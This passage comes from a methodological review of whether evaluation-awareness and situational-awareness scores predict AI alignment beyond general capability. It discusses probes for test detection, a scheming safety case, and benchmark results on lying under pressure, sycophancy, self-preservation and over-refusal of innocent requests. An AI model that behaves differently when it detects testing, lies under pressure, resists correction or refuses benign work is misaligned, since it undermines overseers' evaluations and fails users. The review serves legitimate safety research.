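A researcher could therefore report either almost no relationship or a modest one from the same data. Tieman and Markou chose ranks because ranks fitted the observed relationship with capability better. The result also depended on how they measured capability. It was −0.037 when they controlled only for the gap in capability between the two models, and −0.148 when they also controlled for the pair's average level.

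In that study, the better-fitting control revealed a stronger relationship. A straight-line control can also create a false relationship. If a precursor score and a rate of misbehaviour both follow the same S-shaped curve as general capability rises, the leftover values follow the same pattern after a fitted straight line is subtracted from each. Their partial correlation is then 1, even though the precursor score adds no information beyond general capability.

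The shape of the curve used to control for performance doesn't always matter. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tracked models as they were trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. They correlated the models' scores on pairs of unfamiliar test sets, controlling for performance on the familiar one, and got similar results with straight lines and flexible curves. But the same two test sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, so a relationship between residual scores in one developer's models may not hold for another's.

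### The range of models

Epoch AI warns of inflated correlations in samples that cover many years, and these also affect tests of added information. The table below uses the earlier example of a precursor that adds no information, and changes only the spread of true capability among the models.

| Spread of capability | Precursor and true capability | Precursor and honesty | Reliability of the index | False partial correlation |
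|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Original | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Double | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The correlation between the precursor and honesty rises from 0.25 to 0.81 although the link between them stays the same, so the precursor would look like a poor predictor in a sample of frontier models only and an excellent one in a sample covering many years. The wide sample also makes the index seem very reliable, at 0.94, yet the false partial correlation is slightly larger than before, because capability accounts for more of the variation in the precursor and in honesty, and even a small error in measuring it matters. A high reliability calculated from a wide range of models therefore doesn't rule out a false gain.

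A saturated test, on which most models get nearly full marks, has the opposite effect. If a model has a 98 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test will typically vary by about 1.4 points by chance. If other strong models score within a point or two of it, their ranking is largely due to chance. The test will then correlate weakly with general capability, and a researcher could mistake the weak correlation for evidence of a separate skill.

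One way to reduce the effect of range is to subtract the trend over time from every score, as Krakauer did. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for 96 configurations of recent models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The first factor Zhu extracted from 12 benchmarks then accounted for 59.6 per cent of the common variance, down from 74.5 per cent. However, the data were compatible with any change from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. Subtracting the trend also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly for reasons that a capability score should capture.

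Researchers can also drop the older models and repeat the analysis. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* checked whether older, weaker models had produced the correlations it found. Benchmarks meant to test the same capability correlated no more closely than benchmarks meant to test different ones, and the difference stayed within 0.01 of zero across the versions of the analysis.

### Designing a sound test

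Zhu's study is a useful template, although it concerns four economic benchmarks, which test professional work and the use of software tools. Zhu asked whether these benchmarks measure anything a general score misses. Zhu withheld each one in turn and predicted it from the others, using either their plain average or three factors. To prevent leaks, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted. Compared with the plain average, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. After Zhu removed near-duplicate configurations, which left 89 distinct models, the reduction was 0.038.

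The same method also produced an average gain of 0.048 on the eight ordinary benchmarks, so this result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. The plain average evidently leaves out something about both kinds of benchmark. The gain held for linear methods but reversed for methods built on decision trees, which predicted the economic scores less accurately overall.

A precursor study needs the same comparison, so the researchers should repeat the whole analysis with ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of coding or school mathematics, in place of the situational-awareness test. If residual coding scores predict honesty as well as residual awareness scores do, the gain probably comes from a poor measure of general capability, or from some broader ability that both tests share. The comparison benchmarks should correlate with general capability about as strongly as the precursor test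 does, because the size of a false gain depends on that correlation. In the earlier example, a test that correlated at 0.70 with true capability instead of 0.90 would have a false partial correlation of only 0.13.

The researchers should also test predictions on model families left out of the fitting. For each family, they would fit one prediction with the precursor and one without it on all the other families, then compare the two predictions' errors on the family left out. Zhu divided the data by configuration, so models from one developer could be in both the fitting and the testing data. An awareness score could then improve predictions of honesty merely by indicating which company made a model. It would lose this advantage if the model's whole family were left out of the fitting.

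Researchers should run the analysis with general capability measured as one component and as three, modeled with a straight line, a curve and ranks, and with and without release date. The capability scores should exclude the precursor test. Researchers should choose these versions in advance and report all of them, because otherwise they could pick whichever gives the most interesting answer. Zhu set thresholds for four hypotheses before the analysis and reported that two failed. One of the two required the first factor's share to fall by at least 15 points after adjusting for release date, and it fell by 14.9.

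The report should give the reliability of the general score, the precursor score and the residual score, estimated across different questions, prompts and repeated runs. It should also include how reliable the general score must be for the gain to remain. With only about 20 models, a study may well find no significant gain even when the precursor adds a useful amount of information. The confidence interval will show how large a gain the study could have missed.

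## Whether situational-awareness scores vary independently of general capability

A situational-awareness score measures something distinct from general capability only if equally capable models that differ on it also differ in the same way on other tests of situational awareness. Visual puzzle-solving may meet this standard. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on one set of visual puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a separate collection of abstract puzzles. Only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores to compare, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.20. If situational awareness is also a separate skill, tests of it should correlate more strongly with each other than with general benchmarks.

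### Four kinds of test

The simplest tests ask a model questions about itself and its circumstances. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) has more than 13,000 such questions in seven categories. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, includes some of the dataset's tasks. One asks which way the model could persuade someone, by writing thoughtful replies or by relying on charm and beauty. Any model with broad general knowledge should be able to answer correctly, because language models have no physical appearance, so this task tracks general knowledge by design. Another task asks which of two passages the model is more likely to have written. That depends more on whether the model can recognise its own style, which general knowledge would not enable it to do.

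Agentic tasks require a model to use knowledge of its deployment to get something done. Phuong and colleagues (2025) used such tasks in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes their reasoning that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The tests are meant to show that Gemini lacks one or the other. The external reviewers were not convinced that a "basic" level of situational awareness is the minimum for severe harm. In their view, DeepMind's sources show only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

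Uuk and colleagues thought these tasks were well designed and reported that the models failed the situational-awareness part. That result is useful for a safety case but provides little evidence about whether situational awareness is distinct from general capability. If every model fails, the scores can't be used to identify which ones are unusually aware for their general capability. A strong model may also fail because the task is hard, as happens on FrontierMath, or because it understood its situation but lacked the agentic skill to act on that knowledge. Agentic tests therefore also track general capability by construction, mostly through skill at agent work.

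In a third kind of test, which includes EvalDetectBench, a model sorts transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score, which EvalDetectBench also uses, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a model rates how test-like five transcripts are, giving 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three from tests and 0.6 and 0.2 to two from real use. There are six ways to pair a test transcript with an ordinary one, and the test transcript has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The best overall result among the nine frontier models that Needham and colleagues tested was also 0.83, although scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agent work.

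General knowledge also helps here, because a model trained on text about benchmarks will be able to recognise them. It may even have memorised the public ones, as Uuk and colleagues point out.

The fourth kind is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Researchers use it to check whether the activations differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. The model doesn't have to answer anything, so of the four kinds, probes depend least on the skills that ordinary benchmarks measure, though it is less clear whether they measure a skill at all.

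### Two studies of model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes to study whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly. They used 203 pairs of prompts, each contrasting a test with deployment. At each layer of a model, they averaged the activations separately for the test and deployment prompts and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then ran prompts from one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset through the model, measured how far each prompt's activations lay along that direction, and calculated the AUROC for separating test prompts from deployment prompts. Each model's score was its highest AUROC at any layer.

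They report results for 15 models in four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, since a probe at 0.3 separates the two kinds of prompt as well as one at 0.7, but with the labels reversed. They conclude that this distance follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies it by the same factor.

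The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or measure of fit. Because the distance can't exceed 0.5, no power law could hold indefinitely. The paper names only ten models outside the Qwen family: five versions of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so using each model's best layer gives them more chances to score high. Prompt format also affected the results, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

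The study's biggest weakness is that Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen 2.5 models out of the main analysis. They did so because the models' scores peaked in unusual layers, which seemed consistent with earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training. The appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size, so excluding the family partly because its results looked odd made it easier to find a law relating scores to model size.

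Archit Manek revisited the question in June 2026 in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5. He built his probes from the same kind of prompt pairs and tested them on 400 questions from the same part of the dataset, half from evaluations and half from deployment. He also asked each model directly which of the two each question came from. Guessing would score 0.5 in the last column of the table.

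| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.515 |

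The probe scores go up and down as Qwen models get larger, and fall steadily as Gemma 2 models get larger. With 200 questions of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The drops from 0.792 to 0.690 in Qwen and from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma are too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the difference between Qwen's two largest models could be.

Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised these questions. He gave each model the first 60 per cent of a question and compared its continuation with the real ending. Qwen's continuations overlapped with the real endings about as little as the other families' did. These questions were also harder for all the models to predict, word by word, than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorisation would have made them easier. The models may still have been trained on a lot of text about AI testing in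 general, but the checks remove the most specific reason for excluding Qwen.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Qwen 2.5 doesn't follow the law, and their Gemma results concern different generations, Gemma 3 in one and Gemma 2 in the other. Neither study compares its scores with a general index, and a trend with size alone can't settle whether a score is distinct from general capability. A smooth rise with size could simply reflect general capability, which also rises with size. A decline within a family, as in Gemma 2, is more informative, because Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rises steadily with training compute within a family. It would therefore be surprising if Gemma 2 27B were less capable overall than Gemma 2 2B, so the probe score isn't just a measure of general capability.

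### A skill, or a property of the prompts

The probe does not necessarily measure a separate skill. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest probe score in the table, but did no better than guessing when asked directly and gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the questions. Qwen 2.5 3B has the highest probe score and the lowest accuracy in its family. The correlation between probe score and accuracy is −0.09 across all 11 models, but −0.73 in Qwen and almost exactly 1 in Gemma, so even its direction differs between the two families. With so few models, all these figures are rough, but two measures of the same skill, taken on the same questions, should agree more closely.

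A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model may not use. Evaluation questions and everyday requests differ in length, tone and layout, and a probe can pick up any of those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes still had AUROCs above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that drove the models' own answers below chance. It also cites work by Devbunova (2026) showing that standard probes mainly track prompt format, although probes trained on prompts that separate format from purpose do recover a genuine signal. The Gemma and Qwen probe scores are therefore good evidence that something varies independently of general capability, but poor evidence that it is situational awareness. Testing whether a model uses what a probe detects requires experiments that alter the activations.

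The accuracy column is closer to measuring a skill, and in Qwen it rises with model size, as it would if it depended on general capability. The smaller models are at or near chance, and the three largest score about 0.6, with differences no larger than sampling error. In Gemma 2, however, the smallest model is the best in the whole table and the largest is at chance. That pattern might be real, but Manek used a single wording of the question and counted correct labels, so a model that answers "evaluation" every time would score 0.5 even if it could rank the prompts well. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models on transcripts from Needham's collection and scored them by AUROC, which measures ranking. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B was among the best detectors, though Manek's table doesn't say which version of Gemma it covers. If a model's deficit disappears in another test of the same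 ability, the low score doesn't show that the model lacks that ability.

### What separates good detectors from bad ones

Nayan and colleagues included base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from seven families, so their study shows what detection depends on besides size. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family, and the largest of these gains was more than twice the gain from a tenfold increase in size. In Hardy and colleagues' data, by contrast, tuning slightly lowered the general factor. This difference could mean that detection is distinct from general capability. It could also arise because base models haven't learned to answer direct questions, in which case part of what tuning improved may be instruction following.

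Comparing reasoning modes avoids that problem. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same parameters. Reasoning usually improves mathematics and coding a great deal, but it changed the detection scores by less than 0.015 in every pair that Nayan and colleagues compared. An index that weights mathematics and coding heavily would therefore separate the two modes much more than the detection score does. This is some of the better evidence that detection doesn't simply follow general capability, but it shows only that a gain in one kind of ability left detection almost unchanged. It doesn't show that equally capable models differ in detection.

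Much of the variation between models was related to format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that vary format and purpose separately, so that some genuine requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual chat. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 on the transcripts to 0.491 on these prompts, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Several models that had scored well had been recognising the layout of a benchmark. The best model scored only 0.622 on the new prompts. In a separate experiment, even the mildest rewording of questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, and it moved some models' scores in opposite directions.

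Nayan and colleagues then correlated their measures of evaluation awareness with one another, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. This undermines the idea that evaluation awareness is a single skill that a score could capture, though measurement noise could also produce weak correlations, particularly in models that detect tests little better than chance. The exception was a correlation of −0.79 between detecting tests and resisting changes in how a harmful request is framed, which they report doesn't depend on model size. That result is more relevant to whether test detection helps predict behavior beyond general capability than to whether the two are distinct. Model size is also a weak substitute for general capability, since Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between them.

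Frontier models detect tests much better than these open models, so they might provide clearer evidence. Newer models score higher than older ones in EvalDetectBench, but this again only follows general progress. Comparing models from different companies is more useful. Three flagship models released in February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 0.89, 0.87 and 0.83. If the three were equally capable in general, the 0.06 gap between the highest and lowest scores would be the kind of difference needed to show that situational awareness is distinct from general capability.

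But choices of method can move these scores by as much. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model those five. Li and colleagues, in EvalDetectBench, wrote or adapted 20 questions and chose up to five for each model separately, which raised some models' scores by up to 0.08 and left others unchanged. The source of the ordinary transcripts also mattered. Six judge models all rated transcripts generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those from any other model, and correcting for such differences added another 0.03 to 0.07 to the scores. For comparison, the scores of all 12 models in the benchmark lie within a range of 0.13.

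A low score can also reflect how a model interprets the question. One transcript contains a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that someone will grade the final message. Opus and Gemini treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 noticed it too, but judged the task practical because real work also gets reviewed. On transcripts of software bugs from SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost always chose the answer indicating a test when asked where the interaction came from, but almost never when asked whether the motive was practical, so its answers to the second question are unlikely to reflect a failure to recognise tests.

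Researchers could use data like these to test whether situational-awareness scores vary independently of general capability. They would split the transcripts and questions into two halves, subtract from each half's scores the part that a general index predicts, and check whether the same models score higher or lower than predicted in both halves. This would also show how reliable the residual scores are. Neither Nayan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a check.

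### Awareness scores beside a general measure

Uuk and colleagues report that overall scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with MMLU scores, and take this as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. But a moderate correlation also leaves much of the variance unexplained, so someone who believes the skill is separate could cite the same figure. Which reading is right depends on how much of the unexplained variance is noise and how well MMLU represents general capability.

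*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) concludes that two groupings of questions built into MMLU don't measure one interchangeable ability. It also cites earlier evidence that MMLU mostly tests knowledge, because models don't score higher when they write out their reasoning. A situational-awareness test that requires more reasoning could therefore correlate only moderately with MMLU and still closely track a broader capability index.

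*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Comparison benchmark | Correlation with SimBench | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.94 | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.86 | 26% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.79 | 38% |
| Chatbot Arena Elo (user preference) | 0.71 | 50% |
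| OTIS AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.48 | 77% |

Simulating people looks almost the same as general capability when compared with MMLU-Pro alone, but looks like a separate skill when compared with competition mathematics. Some of this difference may arise because not every model has a score on every benchmark. A single correlation with one benchmark is not enough to show whether a precursor skill is distinct from general capability.

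*AwarenessBench* makes the most direct claim, that awareness is a distinct capability because progress in language modelling or reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it. It tested 18 models on 15 tasks, and its overall score is the average of four parts: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The models scored from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and smaller and older ones generally scored lower. Near the top, the order differs from that of the Epoch index. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.1 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 63.6, whereas Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6. This reversal is suggestive at most, because it involves only two models, which are 2.5 points apart on *AwarenessBench*.

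The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of whether the four parts have much in common. If four scores each have a standard deviation of s and all correlate at r, the standard deviation of their average is

s × √((1 + 3r)/4)

In *AwarenessBench*, the overall score has a standard deviation of 6.5, and its four parts have standard deviations between 6.8 and 9.6. If all four parts had a standard deviation of 8.2, the middle of that range, the average correlation between them would be about 0.50. If their standard deviations differ, the average correlation must lie between about 0.37 and 0.67. The median correlation among the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared was 0.73. The parts of "awareness" therefore seem, if anything, less closely related than ordinary benchmarks are, though noise or a narrower range of models could account for the difference.

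The four tasks in the situational-awareness part are inferring causes, planning (for example, how to rearrange a stack of blocks), choosing appropriate behaviour when someone misuses the model, and judging whether a prompt comes from testing, training or deployment. Only the last matches what the term usually means in this debate. Inferring causes and planning are forms of general reasoning, so they overlap with general capability by design. A gap between this part's score and a general index might come from any of the four tasks.

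### Self-prediction, metacognition and other minds

The same doubts apply to other proposed precursor skills that involve self-knowledge or social reasoning. One is self-prediction, in which a model forecasts its own behaviour or reports on its internal states. Uuk and colleagues cite work by Binder and others (2024) in which the ability to classify internal states did not generalise robustly. They also warn that a model may be repeating a learned template when it correctly describes its own behaviour. One way to separate self-knowledge from general skill is to have a stronger model predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. If the weaker model still predicts itself better, its advantage can't come from general capability.

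One *AwarenessBench* test of metacognition, a model's grasp of its own thinking and knowledge, tracks general capability because of how it is scored. The model answers a difficult question and then states whether it knows how to solve it. It earns credit for being right and claiming to know, or for being wrong and admitting that it doesn't. A model that always claims to know therefore scores exactly its accuracy. Two such models that answer 90 and 40 per cent of the questions correctly would score 90 and 40, though neither has shown any self-knowledge.

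Another of its tasks compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and always states 40 per cent confidence gets full marks, so scores on this task could much more easily vary independently of general capability.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed ability profiles. It uses GPT-4o to rate how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands on 18 scales, including logic, several kinds of knowledge, three aspects of metacognition, and mind modelling (reasoning about what others believe and want). A question about where someone will look for an object that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the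 questions correctly. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

An ability of this kind, unlike a principal component, doesn't change when researchers add other models to the study. That stability would be useful in a precursor score, but none of the 18 scales measures situational awareness.

Across 15 models, scores on the knowledge scales mostly followed model size, but scores on mind modelling did not. Reasoning models did better on mind modelling than their size would suggest, including distilled models (small ones trained to imitate a larger one) with as few as 7 billion parameters. Reasoning models were also better at identifying which information is relevant to a task, one of the metacognition scales. The models differed little on another metacognition scale, knowing what one does and doesn't know, so that scale is less able to distinguish equally capable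 models.

The mind-modelling result rests on only about 300 questions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also isolates skills imperfectly, because the questions used to measure mind modelling at level 4 exclude only those with another demand above 4, so they may still require level 4 logic. Reasoning models improved in logic and mathematics as well as mind modelling. An analyst who controlled only for knowledge would probably find that mind modelling varies independently, but might no longer find this after adding a second component for reasoning.

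## How far general capability already predicts alignment measures

A precursor score can improve the prediction of an alignment measure only by explaining variance that general capability does not. If general capability explained 95 per cent of the variance in honesty, a precursor score could explain at most the remaining 5 per cent. The unexplained share varies greatly between alignment measures, and sometimes between two measures of the same property.

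### Safety benchmarks and the first component

*Safetywashing* was the first broad test. Its title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues used the first principal component of their twelve benchmarks as each model's capability score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and the same models' results on a safety benchmark. They analysed base and chat models separately, and mostly report results for the 26 chat models. These ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise correlations.

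A positive correlation in this study always means that more capable models score as safer. Ren and colleagues reversed any measure on which a high score was bad, for example by replacing the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail. On a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, they gave models lower safety scores for more correct answers. The benchmark's correlation of −0.875 therefore means that more capable models know more about such weapons.

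The table shows some of the results for chat models. The last column is one minus the squared rank correlation, so it refers to variance in the models' ranks. For the two calibration measures, the correlation is with MMLU accuracy instead of the capability score.

| Measure | Correlation with capability | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, Brier score | 0.955 | 9% |
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.822 | 32% |
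| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.812 | 34% |
| Chatbot Arena (user preference) | 0.621 | 61% |
| Calibration, root-mean-square error | 0.201 | 96% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 | 90% |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games) | −0.499 | 75% |
| Avoiding sycophancy (echoing the user's preferred answer) | −0.668 | 55% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 | 23% |

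Ren and colleagues wanted to know when a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one, which requires safety scores to rise with capability. They consider the weapons benchmark hard to misuse in this way because its safety scores fall as capability rises. A negative correlation is still as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same strength, and general capability predicts weapons knowledge better than it predicts scores on ETHICS.

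They compared these correlations with the average correlation among the capability benchmarks, which was 0.675, and treated anything below 0.40 as low. They found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. But even a correlation of 0.80 leaves 36 per cent of the variance unexplained. A precursor with a partial correlation of 0.30 would explain 9 per cent of that remainder, or about 3 percentage points of the total variance. For MACHIAVELLI, where capability leaves 75 per cent unexplained, the same precursor would add about 7 points.

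The study measures how much alignment measures overlap with general capability. It has no precursor scores, so it can't show whether such scores would improve prediction or what accounts for the unexplained variance. A precursor skill might account for some of it, but so might noise or a developer's decision to train against a specific fault. Noise is a particular concern for MACHIAVELLI, because the models' scores on it differed little and small errors could have changed their order.

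The results suggest that a precursor score would have the most room to add information on benchmarks that test behaviour. Capability leaves more than half of the variance unexplained on the behavioural benchmarks (sycophancy, MACHIAVELLI and jailbreaks), compared with at most a third on ETHICS and the weapons benchmark, which test knowledge. Ren and colleagues noticed the same split among the ethics benchmarks, but they warn against assuming it for a new benchmark without measuring. The individual figures are rough because there are only 26 models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between sycophancy and capability runs from about −0.38 to −0.84, so capability could leave anything from 30 to 86 per cent of the variance unexplained.

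### When two tests of one property disagree

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The table contains two measures of calibration, one almost identical to general accuracy and the other almost unrelated to it. The difference comes from the Brier score, which is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

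Here accuracy means the share of correct answers among those given with the same confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and assigns 90 per cent confidence to every answer, while another answers 60 per cent correctly and assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. The second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker one. A lower Brier score is better, so the stronger model appears better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly.

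The root-mean-square error is the square root of the first term alone, so it does not reward accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were noticeably worse calibrated on this measure than base models, and that calibration was only weakly related to accuracy in either group. Training had changed calibration in a way that general capability would not have predicted.

Honesty is a similar case. TruthfulQA, which researchers have often used to measure honesty, has a correlation of 0.81 with capability, which would suggest that capability makes models more honest. On the MASK benchmark, however, honesty has a correlation of −0.60 with training compute, which leaves 64 per cent of the variance unexplained. Ren and colleagues also observe that most frontier models do well on truthfulness benchmarks but often lie when pressured.

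Part of the negative correlation may come from weak models that hold no consistent belief to contradict. One category of MASK's items could test this. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. For most categories, testers have to find out what the model believes. In one, the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so a weak model can't pass as honest merely because it is ignorant. If honesty still falls with training compute on those items, ignorance doesn't explain the decline.

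### One alignment factor or several

If many alignment properties rise and fall together, researchers may need to explain only one score instead of dozens. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked for such a shared factor. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, grouped into honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction) and scheming. In one scenario, the model criticises a flawed business plan and the user objects that he has been through a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism despite the user's credentials. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

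The first principal component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance in the 37 behaviours, and the second explained 7.8 per cent. Pairs of behaviours correlated at 0.54 on average. Petrova and Burden interpret the first component as a general alignment factor, comparable to general intelligence in people.

Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general alignment factor correlated with the index at 0.72, so capability explains about 52 per cent of the variance in the factor. Capability was not removed from the behaviour scores before the factor was extracted. The general alignment factor is therefore partly a capability factor. With 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.89, and capability could explain between 16 and 78 per cent of the variance.

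The published figures allow a rough estimate of what removing capability would do. The alignment factor explains about 60 per cent of the variance in an average behaviour, and capability explains 52 per cent of the factor. If capability affects behaviour only through the factor, it explains about 31 per cent of an average behaviour. The average correlation between behaviours would then fall from 0.54 to

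(0.54 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.33

A general alignment factor would survive, but it would be much weaker.

A model's alignment score can differ from what its capability would predict. Mistral Large 3 scored 2.92, below its smaller relatives Mistral Medium 3.1 (3.16) and Mistral Small 3.2 (3.05). GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about the same as the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's three models placed first, second and fourth, which suggests that alignment training explains some of the variation that capability doesn't. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor itself may exist because developers train for many good behaviours at once. If so, a precursor score that differed between companies could seem to predict alignment even if the skill it measures had no effect on alignment.

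Measurement noise probably explains little of the other half of the factor's variance. The 37 behaviour scores have an internal consistency of 0.978, so their total is very reliable. But anything the scores have in common raises this figure, including biases of the judge that produced them all. In a check on 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating, although the judge and the human raters seldom agreed on which faults a model had shown. Petrova and Burden found that the judge had negligible bias in favour of other Claude models.

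Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the factor. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with general alignment, and describe models with high factor scores as less self-preserving. That reading is right only if a high score on this behaviour means more self-preservation, but their general scale gives high scores for good conduct. The loading is also only −0.113, so the factor and self-preservation share about 1 per cent of their variance. With 24 models, a loading this small can't be distinguished from zero. The result suggests that self-preservation needs its own predictor, since neither the factor nor, presumably, capability would predict it well.

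The results in *Safetywashing* and in Petrova and Burden's study seem to conflict on sycophancy, which is a problem for forecasts based on capability. More capable models were more sycophantic in *Safetywashing*'s 2024 sample. They were probably less sycophantic in Petrova and Burden's, where avoiding sycophancy goes with a high score on a factor that rises with capability. The two studies used very different tests, which may explain the reversal. Developers may also have started training against sycophancy in the meantime. If so, a trend line fitted to the older models would have wrongly predicted more sycophancy in the newer ones. A precursor might have given a better projection, but only if its relationship with sycophancy had stayed the same.

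In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied far more models and did not find a single alignment factor. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with a formula like Epoch AI's, but with a separate difficulty and slope for each question. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight ability estimates for the 134 models with complete scores.

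| Number of factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One | 47% |
| Two | 69% |
| Three | 77% |

The single factor fitted poorly, with a misfit of 0.32 on an index where values below 0.06 count as close. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, although some of their checks favoured two. Refusal strictness separates models that decline most requests from those that answer most. Models that score high on it do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains innocent requests that look harmful.

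This trade-off affects how researchers should test a precursor. Suppose models that recognise tests become more cautious in them. They would refuse more harmful requests, raising their HarmBench scores, but also more innocent ones, lowering their OR-Bench-Hard scores. These effects could cancel out in an average of the two scores, and test awareness would seem not to matter. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between abilities was only 0.10, so a simple average would lose a lot of information.

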